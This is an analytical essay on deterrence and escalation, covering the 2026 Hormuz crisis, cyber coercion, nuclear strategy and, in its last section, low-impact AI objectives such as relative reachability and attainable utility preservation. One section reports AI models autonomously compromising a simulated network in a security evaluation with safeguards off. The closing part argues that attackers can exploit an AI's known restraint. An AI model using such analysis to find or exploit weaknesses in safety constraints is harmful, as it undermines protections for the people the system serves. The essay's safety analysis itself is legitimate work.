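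The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Strait of Hormuz* reports that the number of ships in the strait fell by 70 percent after the war began. According to The New Arab's *Strait of Hormuz*, tanker traffic fell to 10–15 percent of normal within days, and at least two Iranian missiles hit Bahrain's oil refinery on 5 March. Israel bombed Iranian oil facilities on 7 March. According to ACLED's *Iran targets the global oil market*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to retaliate against energy sites across the Gulf and warned of oil at $200 a barrel. More attacks on energy sites and shipping followed. Iran also laid mines and repeatedly closed the strait to all traffic.

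Much of the harm fell on countries that were not fighting. IEMed's *The Iran War and How the World Sleepwalked into an Energy Crisis* argues that Iran's strategy was to impose the greatest possible economic cost on its neighbours and the world. Asian countries that import Gulf energy suffered fuel shortages and blackouts. In mid-March, Goldman Sachs projected that if the conflict lasted through April, the economies of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could shrink by 3 to 5 percent in 2026, and those of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14 percent (Manara Magazine, 2026). The Gulf states also had to use expensive interceptors to shoot down cheap drones.

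After a fragile ceasefire in April, a broader deal in mid-June was to reopen the strait and stop the fighting for sixty days. Max Boot, a defence analyst writing for CFR, says critics widely saw the deal as appeasement because President Trump had failed to reopen the strait by force. Iran let limited traffic through, but the truce collapsed on 8 July, and within days Iran announced that the strait was closed again. Trump revived an American naval blockade and announced a 20 percent toll on cargo, while Iran repeatedly threatened to charge ships its own "user fees".

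Writing for Derasat, AlUbaydli calls "escalation dominance" the favoured buzzword of the war but does not conclude that either side had it. Under his demanding definition, at every rung of the escalation ladder the dominant side must be able to impose greater costs, tolerate retaliation better, or credibly threaten a further step that its opponent could match only at disproportionate cost.

Neither side clearly met that standard, and commentators disagreed about which had the upper hand. In April, *Iran's military may be decimated, but it's winning the energy war* (Blum, 2026) pointed to Iran's control over who received cargoes through the strait. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that Iran only had to show it could turn the Gulf's main energy route into a battlefield, not defeat the US Navy. In May, the BESA Centre, an Israeli research institute quoted in Gulf News' *Control of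 vital oil waterway emerges as Iran's substitute*, argued instead that a long closure would hurt Iran more than its rivals, because most Iranian trade uses the same strait, and that attacks on Gulf infrastructure had failed to coerce the Gulf states. American forces were far stronger in open combat, but Iran could disrupt trade more cheaply than anyone could protect it. Kahn's definition fits this case better because it allows a side to dominate in only one region of the ladder.

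An attacker whose threat to one piece of infrastructure is losing its force can look for another to threaten. Stephen N R's *Iran’s Hormuz weapon is slipping away. What’s Tehran’s next move?* reported that by the end of August, Gulf oil exports were recovering while Iran's were under pressure. A week later, Stephen N R's *Hormuz to Red Sea* described Iran widening the conflict to the Red Sea with the help of its Houthi allies in Yemen. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to the Red Sea that bypasses Hormuz. The Jerusalem Post's *How the Iran war could affect oil prices* reports that attacks on the kingdom's energy infrastructure put the pipeline out of action and stopped loading at the port of Yanbu.

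The war is poor evidence that a low limit makes a defender vulnerable, because the United States had no such limit. It killed Iran's leader, and after the June deal failed, its forces hit hundreds of military targets, according to DW. Iran could still renew its threat. In the blackout calculation, even heavy bombing did not raise x, the chance of ending the attacker's access, high enough to be decisive. Boot described Trump's choice as accepting an Iranian toll or running a serious risk of escalation. A defender that has ruled out escalation from the start faces a similar choice.

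Iran's gains were uncertain too. It won a temporary truce and great influence over shipping, but its attacks also provoked a blockade that restricted its own exports. The blockade answered the closure roughly in kind, which was possible because Iran also depended on the strait, whereas a criminal gang does not. Juneau (2026), in *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium*, expected Tehran to rebuild its deterrence around the threat to Hormuz and the Gulf states, so its leaders may have judged the threat a success regardless of the harm to Iran.

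### Evidence that defenders hold back after cyberattacks

Governments often respond to cyberattacks with less force than they could. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, calls this the West's "punishment problem", in which other states repeatedly attack Western interests and Western leaders warn that the attacks are grave but don't punish them effectively. Public opinion may be part of the reason.

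Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). A firebreak in strategy is a threshold that people hesitate to cross, here the one between cyberattacks and attacks with bombs. About 1,000 people took part, according to *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019). Each considered one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, which combined three means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout), according to slides Schneider presented at NSI (2018). By holding the effect constant and changing the means, the researchers could see whether people react to the harm alone.

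They did not react to the harm alone. Good Authority gives the figures for attacks that killed thousands of Americans:

| Means of attack | Support for retaliatory airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

The differences are real but moderate, and an attacker could not safely rely on them. In the earlier worked example, a 19 percent chance of a disastrous response was enough to stop an attacker from escalating. Survey support doesn't measure how likely a president is to order airstrikes, but 42 percent support hardly guarantees restraint. The electricity company differs in an important way, because its published rule removes the attacker's doubt about how it will respond.

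Other experiments found a similar reluctance. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2020) showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television reports of attacks on infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones increased support for military retaliation. In an 800-person survey reported by The Monkey Cage (2018), about 52 percent chose to de-escalate a cyber crisis, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred stronger options.

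All these respondents were judging hypothetical attacks from a distance. An Atlantic Council analysis adds that the record of restraint comes from day-to-day competition between states, and that there is no evidence it would last through a military crisis. Volt Typhoon's access matters most in such a crisis.

### Why cyber threats seldom win concessions

The evidence suggests that cyber threats are not an easy way to get concessions, even when defenders hold back. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) argues that cyber power has limited value for coercion on its own and works better combined with other forms of power. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018), which Newsome (2018) described in a review as an academic answer to hysteria about the subject, is similarly sceptical about cyber coercion between rival states.

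Part of the difficulty is that attackers are often vague. Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that only a small share of cyber operations aim to coerce, and that states often deny responsibility, hide behind proxies and make no clear demand. A target that does not know who is threatening it, or what they want, cannot easily comply. An attacker who describes a coming attack in enough detail to be believed may also reveal the access it needs, which the target can then close (*Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, War on the Rocks). In the blackout calculation, this means a high x, so the defender does well to hold out. By contrast, Iran could openly threaten a tanker without losing the ability to hit it with missiles and drones.

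Defenders can hold back and still refuse to concede, as Truman did with de Gaulle. The victim of a cyberattack can expel the intruder, repair the damage and leave its policy unchanged. A public may have little desire either to strike back, which the surveys measure, or to give in, which the studies of coercion measure.

Retaliation may achieve little. In a separate study that Marks describes, Valeriano and Jensen concluded that "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". An American operation disabled a Russian propaganda organisation on the day of the 2018 elections, but Marks reports no evidence that it discouraged Moscow from further attacks. Kreps and Schneider also saw more promise in disabling an adversary's ability to attack than in frightening it. If they are right, a defender who gives up punishment in cyberspace loses little at ordinary levels of conflict, as long as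 it can still defend itself.

The low success rate may still understate the danger, because the strongest threats may never lead to an attack, as in the escalation game. If a government quietly dropped a policy because it feared for its power grid, no database of cyberattacks would record it. The criminal cases also show that cyber threats can succeed when the attacker names a price, the victim can pay it quickly, and paying seems much cheaper than the disruption. A state that demands that its opponent abandon an ally is asking for much more, and the opponent cannot deliver it quickly.

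### More attackers with the means

Until recently, an attacker needed a skilled team to break into a well-defended network. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not planted a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

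The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public versions should be harder to misuse. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But criminals already have less capable tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many using cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Those attackers exploited old weaknesses.

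Lower preparation costs change which attackers a defender can deter. In the earlier all-pay contest, a limit above 8 deterred an attacker who had to spend 2 on preparation. If preparation cost only 0.2, the limit would have to be above 9.8. Attacking also becomes worthwhile for people who want less, including some with no territory, reputation or infrastructure of their own to lose. They would still have to make a clear demand, convince the victim that they could carry out the threat, and collect payment without being caught. So far, AI models have reduced the cost of breaking in much more clearly than they have solved those problems.

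## What nuclear strategy says about a defender who will not escalate

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, said that the United States would depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly". This policy, which became known as massive retaliation, cost less than matching the Soviet army in Europe. But it gave the country one enormous response and few small ones, which was the opposite of the electricity company's problem.

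Critics expected the Soviet Union to take advantage with small attacks. Henry Kissinger argued in 1957 that Moscow could keep each provocation too small to seem worth an all-out war. For example, it might delay a convoy to West Berlin, then close a road, then occupy a district. No president would start a nuclear war over any one of these steps, but together they would give Moscow the city.

An attacker can exploit a policy of massive retaliation by keeping its attacks too small to trigger a response. A commitment to low-impact responses has the opposite weakness, because the attacker can escalate beyond the highest level the defender is willing to use.

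| Defender's policy | Response to a small attack | Response to a large attack | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive retaliation | Nuclear war or nothing | Nuclear war | Attack in steps too small to justify nuclear war |
| Flexible response | A limited response that might grow | A larger response, up to nuclear war | Attack where the defender seems to care less |
| Low-impact commitment | A limited response | A limited response | Raise the stakes past the limit |

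The United States could fix its lack of small responses by buying more troops and smaller weapons, because nobody objected to such responses in principle. A low-impact defender cannot use that fix, because it has ruled out the responses it lacks.

### Flexible response

The Kennedy administration began adding smaller options in 1961, and NATO adopted flexible response as its official strategy in 1967. The alliance would meet an attack at a suitable level and threaten to escalate. This made its threats easier to believe, and Miles notes that a less drastic response might also slow a conflict and give both sides time to find a way out.

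Flexible response is less ambitious than escalation dominance because it only has to leave the attacker unsure of winning. In Miles's account of a war between Russia and the United States, Russian leaders considering escalation would see three plausible outcomes: Russia wins, the United States wins, or events get out of control and everyone loses. They might hold back even if they did not believe the United States was stronger at every level.

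An attacker who knows that the defender is committed to low-impact responses no longer faces most of that uncertainty. It only has to worry about whether its own escalation will work and what accidents it might cause.

NATO's strategy still left doubt about the highest level of escalation. An American president might have to risk Boston to save Berlin, and the Soviet Union might not believe that he would. Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz, writing for the Stimson Center, say that NATO kept its doctrine deliberately ambiguous and never fully resolved this problem. They distinguish protecting an ally from the simpler task of deterring a nuclear attack on one's own country, where few people doubt that a state would retaliate.

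By 1970 the declared US policy was assured destruction, the ability to destroy much of the Soviet Union's population and industry after absorbing a first strike. *Back to the Future* (Payne and Costlow, 2023) quotes President Nixon asking whether a president under nuclear attack should have only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". In 1973 Fred Iklé, who soon became head of the US arms control agency, criticised a policy that called for a massive, instant strike on civilians. According to an item in the Congressional Record, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied that Iklé had greatly overstated how rigid the doctrine was. In early 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, announced that the United States would plan for more limited nuclear strikes.

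### Nitze's scenario

Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, thought that new Soviet missiles could defeat these plans. He published his argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the crisis he feared, which would unfold in four steps:

1. The Soviet Union destroys America's land-based missiles while limiting the number of civilians it kills.
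2. It tells the president to surrender or die.
3. The president still has missiles on submarines and bombers in the air. He can use them against Soviet cities, but the inhabitants have already left or taken shelter.
4. If he attacks the cities, the Soviet Union destroys American cities with the missiles it has kept back. If he surrenders, he saves 100 million American lives.

The land-based missiles mattered because submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their hardened silos. Without the land-based missiles, the president would have few options between a massacre and surrender. If we work backward from the last step, as in the escalation game, we find that he would surrender. Soviet leaders who foresaw this could make the first move.

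This is the problem in Cold War strategy closest to the low-impact defender's. The president has plenty of weapons left, but he holds back because using them would kill millions of people and save nobody. The electricity company holds back for a similar reason, but it has announced its decision in advance, whereas the president would decide when the time came.

Nitze considered the attack very unlikely. He worried more about how Soviet leaders would behave if they thought it would work. In October 1962 they had backed down over Cuba, and he expected an American president to back down in the next such crisis. He saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as an example of the risk-taking he had predicted. The invasion is weak evidence for his theory, because the United States had no commitment to defend Afghanistan and Moscow had its own reasons to prop up a client government next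 door.

Nitze had already put his case to Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate for president, at a meeting in Plains, Georgia, in July 1976. He cited a study that calculated that by the mid-1980s American forces that had survived a first strike could kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance, Harold Brown and others objected that this was a worst case, based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting.

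Even if the figure of 4.5 percent was right, it represented about 12 million Soviet people. The first strike would not have looked very limited to the president either. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of the US Congress, estimated that an attack on American missile silos would kill between 2 million and 20 million people. Soviet leaders would have had to count on the president to decide calmly after that many Americans had died.

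The formula for critical risk shows how confident an attacker must be that the United States will surrender. Suppose the attacker values an American surrender at 10 and would lose 990 if the United States retaliated. It should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below 10/1,000, or 1 percent. A president who would probably surrender could therefore still deter the attack, unless the attacker was more than 99 percent sure of the surrender. A defender committed to low-impact responses loses this protection if everyone believes it will keep that commitment.

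Nitze's proposed remedy was to build many cheap shelters and move a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to hit. It would not have required the president to become more ruthless. Carter's administration later planned a version with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, in which an attacker would have had to use at least 23 warheads for each missile destroyed. This is deterrence by denial, which a low-impact commitment permits, although Nitze wanted it to protect weapons that such a defender could never use. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981.

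### Jervis's reply

Robert Jervis's *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) broadly defended assured destruction against flexible response. Advocates of flexible response objected that a threat to destroy cities was hard to believe, and that carrying it out if deterrence failed would be catastrophic. Advocates of assured destruction objected that limited nuclear options were expensive, dangerous and unlikely to work.

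Jervis argued that advocates of flexible response misunderstood what nuclear weapons had changed. In earlier wars, a state could protect its own people by defeating the enemy's army. Once both superpowers could destroy each other's cities even after being attacked, military success no longer offered that protection, so the fear of total destruction would influence both sides at every stage, whether they were threatening force or using a little of it.

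If he was right, superiority at a particular level gives a state much less of an advantage than the ladder suggests. A side that is losing a conventional battle can still frighten the winner, because neither side can be sure the war will stay conventional. Even after the president in Nitze's scenario has lost his land-based missiles, Soviet leaders could still lose their cities.

The theory of the nuclear revolution, which Jervis helped to develop, makes testable predictions. As quoted in *Variable MADness*, he expected peace between the superpowers, few crises, and a status quo that was "relatively easy to maintain". He also expected political outcomes to have little to do with either the nuclear or the conventional balance.

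The Cuban missile crisis is a good test of whether nuclear superiority decides the outcome of a crisis, because the United States was far ahead. It could have launched between 1,000 and 2,000 nuclear warheads at the Soviet Union, which had 38 intercontinental missiles and about 160 bombers with some 260 warheads. Khrushchev did remove his missiles from Cuba, but Kennedy promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In Jervis's view, the crisis looked more like a compromise as historians learned more about it.

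Some of Kennedy's advisers thought that nuclear superiority helped. Kennedy was sceptical, remarking that the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway". In 1961 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him that some Soviet nuclear forces would probably hit the United States even if it struck first.

Jervis's argument helps a low-impact defender less than it first appears to, because it makes the weaker side safer only if that side might still do something terrible. The Soviet Union in 1962 was outnumbered, but it had not promised to leave its weapons unused. A defender that has made such a promise can hope that the attacker fears accidents or other people's reactions, but not that the attacker fears the defender itself.

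Later writers have challenged the theory by pointing out that states kept competing for nuclear advantage long after they could destroy each other. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four such books, argues that parts of them still support the theory, because they also treat the danger of unintended escalation as a restraint on war.

### Kroenig's defence of superiority

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, accepts that nuclear crises are contests in risk-taking but argues that the nuclear balance affects who will take more risk. In his view, a state with superior forces can accept a higher risk because it would suffer less in a nuclear war, since it could destroy some of the enemy's weapons before they were launched. He developed the argument in a 2013 article and in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), whose title is a reply to that of a 1984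 book by Jervis.

The critical-risk formula gives the same result. If both sides value the prize at 10, a superior side that would lose 90 in a nuclear war should accept a risk of up to 10 percent, while an inferior side that would lose 190 should accept only up to 5 percent. If the risk rises gradually during a crisis, the inferior side should therefore give way first.

Jervis's supporters can use the same formula. Suppose both sides value the prize at 10, and a nuclear war would destroy almost everything either side values, so that the superior side would lose 990 and the inferior side 1,000. Their critical risks are 1 percent and 0.99 percent, but the inferior side would have the higher one if it valued the prize at 11. Jervis's supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether superiority can make a nuclear war much less terrible for the side that has it. It plausibly could against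 a state with a handful of vulnerable missiles, but hardly against Russia.

A defender with a fixed limit on risk, such as never accepting more than a 1 percent chance of disaster, does not become more willing to stand firm when better protection reduces the harm it would suffer in a war. If the defender instead limits expected harm, meaning the probability of disaster multiplied by the damage, it can accept twice the risk when it halves the damage.

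### Objections to seeking escalation dominance

A state might accept Kroenig's reasoning and still find dominance too difficult or dangerous to pursue. Miles points out that only one side can have it. It may calm a particular crisis, but over time it gives the weaker side a reason to build more weapons. Miles thinks the United States can reasonably seek it only against small nuclear powers that cannot afford to compete, such as North Korea.

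Missile defence shows why the size of an attacker's arsenal matters so much. A defence that stops 90 percent of missiles lets one through on average when 10 are fired, but it must stop 99 percent to do as well against 100. Attacking missiles are also cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so a large rival can restore the threat for less than the defender spends removing it.

Fitzsimmons doubts that leaders could use escalation dominance as planned even if they had it. In a crisis they are short of time and good intelligence, and a side that believes itself dominant may underestimate its opponent's resolve. The weaker side may escalate while it still has a chance. New weapons have also made it harder to judge which steps on the escalation ladder are higher. It is not obvious whether a Russian cyberattack on the American power grid would be a smaller step than a missile strike on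 a European base.

American war games suggest that escalation can surprise professionals. In a 2004 game, escalation got out of control and surprised both the players and the people running it. This was one of several such episodes in major games of the period, and it was part of the reason the Air Force commissioned the RAND study of thresholds.

Preble and Ruiz object that advocates of superiority confuse deterrence with compellence. They argue that a force that can survive an attack and retaliate is enough to deter, and that anything more looks like preparation for a first strike. Kennedy warned in 1963 against forcing a nuclear opponent to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war".

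These are good arguments against trying to dominate a nuclear rival, but they don't show that a defender can safely do without strong responses. Fitzsimmons still wants the United States to have a wide range of options, including nuclear ones. Preble and Ruiz want a force that can inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Hardly anyone in this debate recommends that a nuclear state be known to have ruled out every large response.

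### Small wars between nuclear powers

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability–instability paradox in 1965, before Powell modelled it. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can attack at a lower level without much fear. If nobody expects a defender to use its largest weapons, it must therefore be able to win, or at least hold out, with smaller ones.

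India limited its response in the Kargil War of 1999. A year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied positions on the Indian side. India used its air force but ordered it not to cross the line, and kept its army from attacking Pakistani bases and supply routes on the other side. These restrictions increased Indian casualties. By early July Pakistan was close to defeat in the area, and on 12 July its prime minister called for a withdrawal.

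India, the defender, kept to a limit, let Pakistan see it, and won. India had a much stronger army and could use it where the fighting took place without crossing the line. It also had its own nuclear weapons, which Pakistan had to consider before escalating. The case therefore supports a commitment to limited responses only where the defender can win within its limit and the attacker still has reason to fear going past it.

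Indian leaders acted as though nuclear war was possible, whereas a simple version of the paradox suggests they would have ruled it out. When the army chief said that a second front might be necessary, the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, reminded him that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. India's national security adviser later said that crossing the line would have risked nuclear use. Pakistan's nuclear weapons helped keep the war small, though they may also have encouraged Pakistan to start it.

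### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

A no-first-use pledge is the closest thing in nuclear policy to a published limit. China has had one since its first nuclear test in 1964. India adopted one after its 1998 tests, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks. The Soviet Union made the pledge in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

The United States has never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. At the Plains meeting, Carter's advisers told him that the country had always expected it might have to do so to defend its allies in Europe and Asia. In 1982 four former officials, including Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, proposed that NATO give up first use and strengthen its conventional forces. They argued that nobody could expect a nuclear war to stay limited, so a threat to start one was neither believable nor wise. A group of West German writers replied that the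 pledge would make a conventional war in Europe more likely by reducing the risk to the Soviet Union. The Biden administration considered a similar pledge and rejected it in 2022, citing the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were developing.

The two sides of the debate disagree about how much the threat of first use deters and how much danger it adds. Giving up first use may remove a doubt that helps deter an adversary, if there is even a modest chance that it would happen. If nobody believes the threat, giving it up loses little deterrence and weakens the adversary's reason to strike first.

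In 2017, Chinese and Indian troops faced each other for more than two months at Doklam, near the border with Bhutan, in a standoff that tested part of this argument. Both countries had no-first-use policies, and neither seems to have feared nuclear war. The standoff ended with a return to the status quo, as India wanted. The pledges may have made the confrontation less dangerous but also more likely, since feeling safe from nuclear war may be why China was willing to provoke a crisis over a small piece of land.

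Adversaries may also disbelieve a pledge of restraint. NATO governments gave little weight to the Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982, and East German documents found after reunification showed that Warsaw Pact exercises had included early nuclear strikes. An attacker may similarly doubt a defender's commitment to low-impact responses. That doubt would help the defender in a contest of threats, but the defender would also lose the trust that its restraint was supposed to earn.

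A country that keeps a no-first-use pledge can still answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, but a low-impact defender has given up even that response.

### What the statistics show

Two articles published in the same issue of *International Organization* in 2013 appeared to reach opposite conclusions. Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, counting each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for 52 observations. The state with more nuclear warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases (54 percent), while the state with fewer did so in 4 of 26 (15 percent).

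Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time and non-nuclear states about 32 percent. After allowing for other differences, they found that nuclear weapons did not make such threats more likely to succeed.

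| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Crises between nuclear states | Explicit demands backed by threats of force |
| Comparison | More warheads against fewer | Nuclear weapons against none |
| Success | A state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in to the demand |
| Success rates | 54% and 15% | 20% and 32% |

The two results are compatible. Having more warheads than a nuclear rival may help in a crisis even if having nuclear weapons does not help a state make demands. Kroenig's measure of success also includes deterrence, since a state can achieve its goals by keeping what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann excluded deterrent threats. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence because they cannot easily seize territory and using them would bring a severe backlash.

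Kroenig's small sample makes his result sensitive to judgements about individual crises. If he had counted Cuba as a compromise, as Jervis does, rather than an American victory, the success rate for superior states would have fallen to 50 percent, and two more such changes would have reduced it to 42 percent. The 52 observations are also not independent, because one side's success usually means the other's failure, and the United States and the Soviet Union appear repeatedly.

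Selection effects are a more serious problem for both studies. As with cyber threats, the easiest victories may never appear in the data. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes. In 50 of them, the other side gives in before anyone makes a threat. In the other 50, the nuclear state makes a threat and succeeds 10 times. Its recorded success rate is 20 percent, although it got its way in 60 of the 100 disputes. A non-nuclear state that has to threaten in all 100 disputes and succeeds in 32 would have a higher recorded rate, 32 percent, despite getting its way about half as often.

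The bias can also go the other way. A state with nuclear superiority might start a crisis only when it already expects to win for other reasons, such as a stronger army nearby. Its victories would then make nuclear superiority look more useful than it is. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection, but no correction can supply the missing cases in which a government never had to make a threat.

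In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022), David Logan re-examined two prominent studies using new data. Researchers had usually measured the nuclear balance by counting warheads, but governments also consider how accurate the weapons are and how many would survive an attack, and they often have poor information about the other side. The results changed when Logan changed the measure, which weakens confident claims in either direction.

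None of these studies covered defenders that had publicly renounced escalation. The nearest evidence is Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear states usually failed to get what they demanded, even though many of their targets had no nuclear weapons. The ability to escalate further than the target was evidently not enough to produce a concession. But those states were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and their targets knew it. An intruder who is willing to black out a city may not be as reluctant to escalate.

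### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argued in 2019 that researchers disagree partly because they treat all nuclear crises as alike. Bell and Macdonald sort crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. The incentive is strong when, for example, one side might lose its whole arsenal in a first strike. Control is weaker when red lines are unclear, communication is slow, or local commanders can launch weapons themselves.

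| Kind of crisis | Incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Control over escalation | What mainly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability–instability | Weak | Good | Conventional forces | Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Good | Conventional forces at lower levels, nuclear forces higher up | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Poor | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Poor | Nuclear forces | A possible war between the United States and North Korea |

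Kahn's ladder and escalation dominance fit a staircase crisis, in which leaders choose each step deliberately. Jervis's argument fits brinkmanship better. During the Cuban missile crisis, official messages took about six hours to arrive. American forces attacked a Soviet submarine with depth charges without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo.

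On this account, Kroenig's data may contain more crises in which nuclear superiority matters, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's contain more that conventional forces decided. Bell and Macdonald offer this as a possibility and did not classify all the cases to check it. Doing so might not show much, since Kroenig's 20 crises, divided among four kinds, would average five each. It would also require judgement about what leaders believed at the time.

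These categories help show where a low-impact commitment hurts the defender most. In a stability–instability crisis, the defender needs good responses at the lower level and loses little by renouncing the higher one. In a staircase crisis, the attacker can deliberately escalate to a level where it knows the defender will not follow. The electricity company is in much the same position if the intruder can turn the power off and on at will. In a brinkmanship crisis, the danger depends partly on accidents that neither side chooses, so even a restrained defender may benefit from the attacker's fear of them, but only if it is willing to stand firm while the risk grows.

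### Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine

In December 2021 President Biden said that sending American troops to defend Ukraine was "not on the table". Western governments had thus announced a limit on their response before Russia invaded in February 2022. Nobody can say whether Russia would have invaded if Biden had said nothing, because Vladimir Putin seems to have expected a quick victory over Ukraine itself.

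On the day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. In September 2022, as Russia prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory with all available means and added that this was not a bluff.

The threats had mixed results. NATO sent no troops to fight and refused to impose a no-fly zone, citing fear of nuclear war as one reason. It also delayed sending some weapons. But Ukraine did not surrender, and its supporters kept increasing their help. The United States sent rocket launchers in 2022 and agreed to send tanks in 2023, and the first F-16 fighters arrived from European countries in 2024. In November 2022, Russian troops left the city of Kherson, about six weeks after Moscow had declared it part of Russia forever.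 Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024.

Russia was thus more successful at deterring NATO from joining the war than at compelling anyone to give something up, which fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings. The war also shows that a public limit on one kind of response can leave room for a great deal of resistance. Western governments refused to fight Russia themselves but could still supply Ukraine's forces.

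Western governments raised their support for Ukraine in steps, none of which seemed large enough to justify nuclear war. This was in effect the method that critics of massive retaliation had once expected Moscow to use against the West. After Biden let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia in November 2024, Putin approved a revised doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use. Two days later Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro.

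The absence of a nuclear attack is consistent with two explanations. Russia's nuclear threats may always have been a bluff, in which case the West could have helped Ukraine faster, or Russia may have had a real red line that Western caution kept the war from crossing.

Western governments also never ruled out a severe response if Russia used a nuclear weapon. In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Washington had privately warned Moscow of "catastrophic consequences", but he did not say publicly what these would be. A defender known to be committed to low-impact responses could not have made that warning credible. It would have had to rely on others to restrain Russia, such as China, whose leader, Xi Jinping, spoke out that November against the use or threat of nuclear weapons.

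## Low-impact AI systems facing unrestricted attackers

An AI system may be unable to abandon a commitment to restraint in a crisis, as a government could, because its designers can build the limit into the objective that determines what it does. Researchers have designed such limits mainly to prevent accidents, and an attacker who understands the design can exploit it.

### Ways of measuring impact

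Harmless-sounding goals can justify drastic actions. For example, an AI told to filter spam from an inbox could succeed by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest that designers need not list everything such a system must avoid. They can instead make it avoid large changes of any kind. The system maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R is its impact on the world, and μ is the weight on impact. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u but not R, so that no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact.

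R is hard to define because every action has endless small effects. One proposal is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measure how much the AI's activity changes their probabilities. Only effects that the AI can predict should count. If it makes breakfast for a capricious voter and the meal unpredictably swings a close election, its impact is still low.

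Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the system's reward at every step. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty, the system would still break the eggs, but it would not break a vase to take a slightly shorter route across a room.

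Their measure, relative reachability, compares the present state of the world with a baseline, the state against which the penalty measures change. For every possible state s, let R(x; s) be how easily the system could reach s from x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average, over all s, of

max[R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0].

The measure counts lost possibilities and ignores new ones. Breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one because it makes more states unreachable. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system can return to the baseline, would penalize both equally.

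Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by the system's ability to pursue other goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be the best score it could achieve on goal i after taking action a. The penalty for a is the sum, over all the chosen goals, of

|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

which they then rescale and multiply by a weight. This method is called attainable utility preservation. The designers hope that a system that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, once someone corrects its instructions. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

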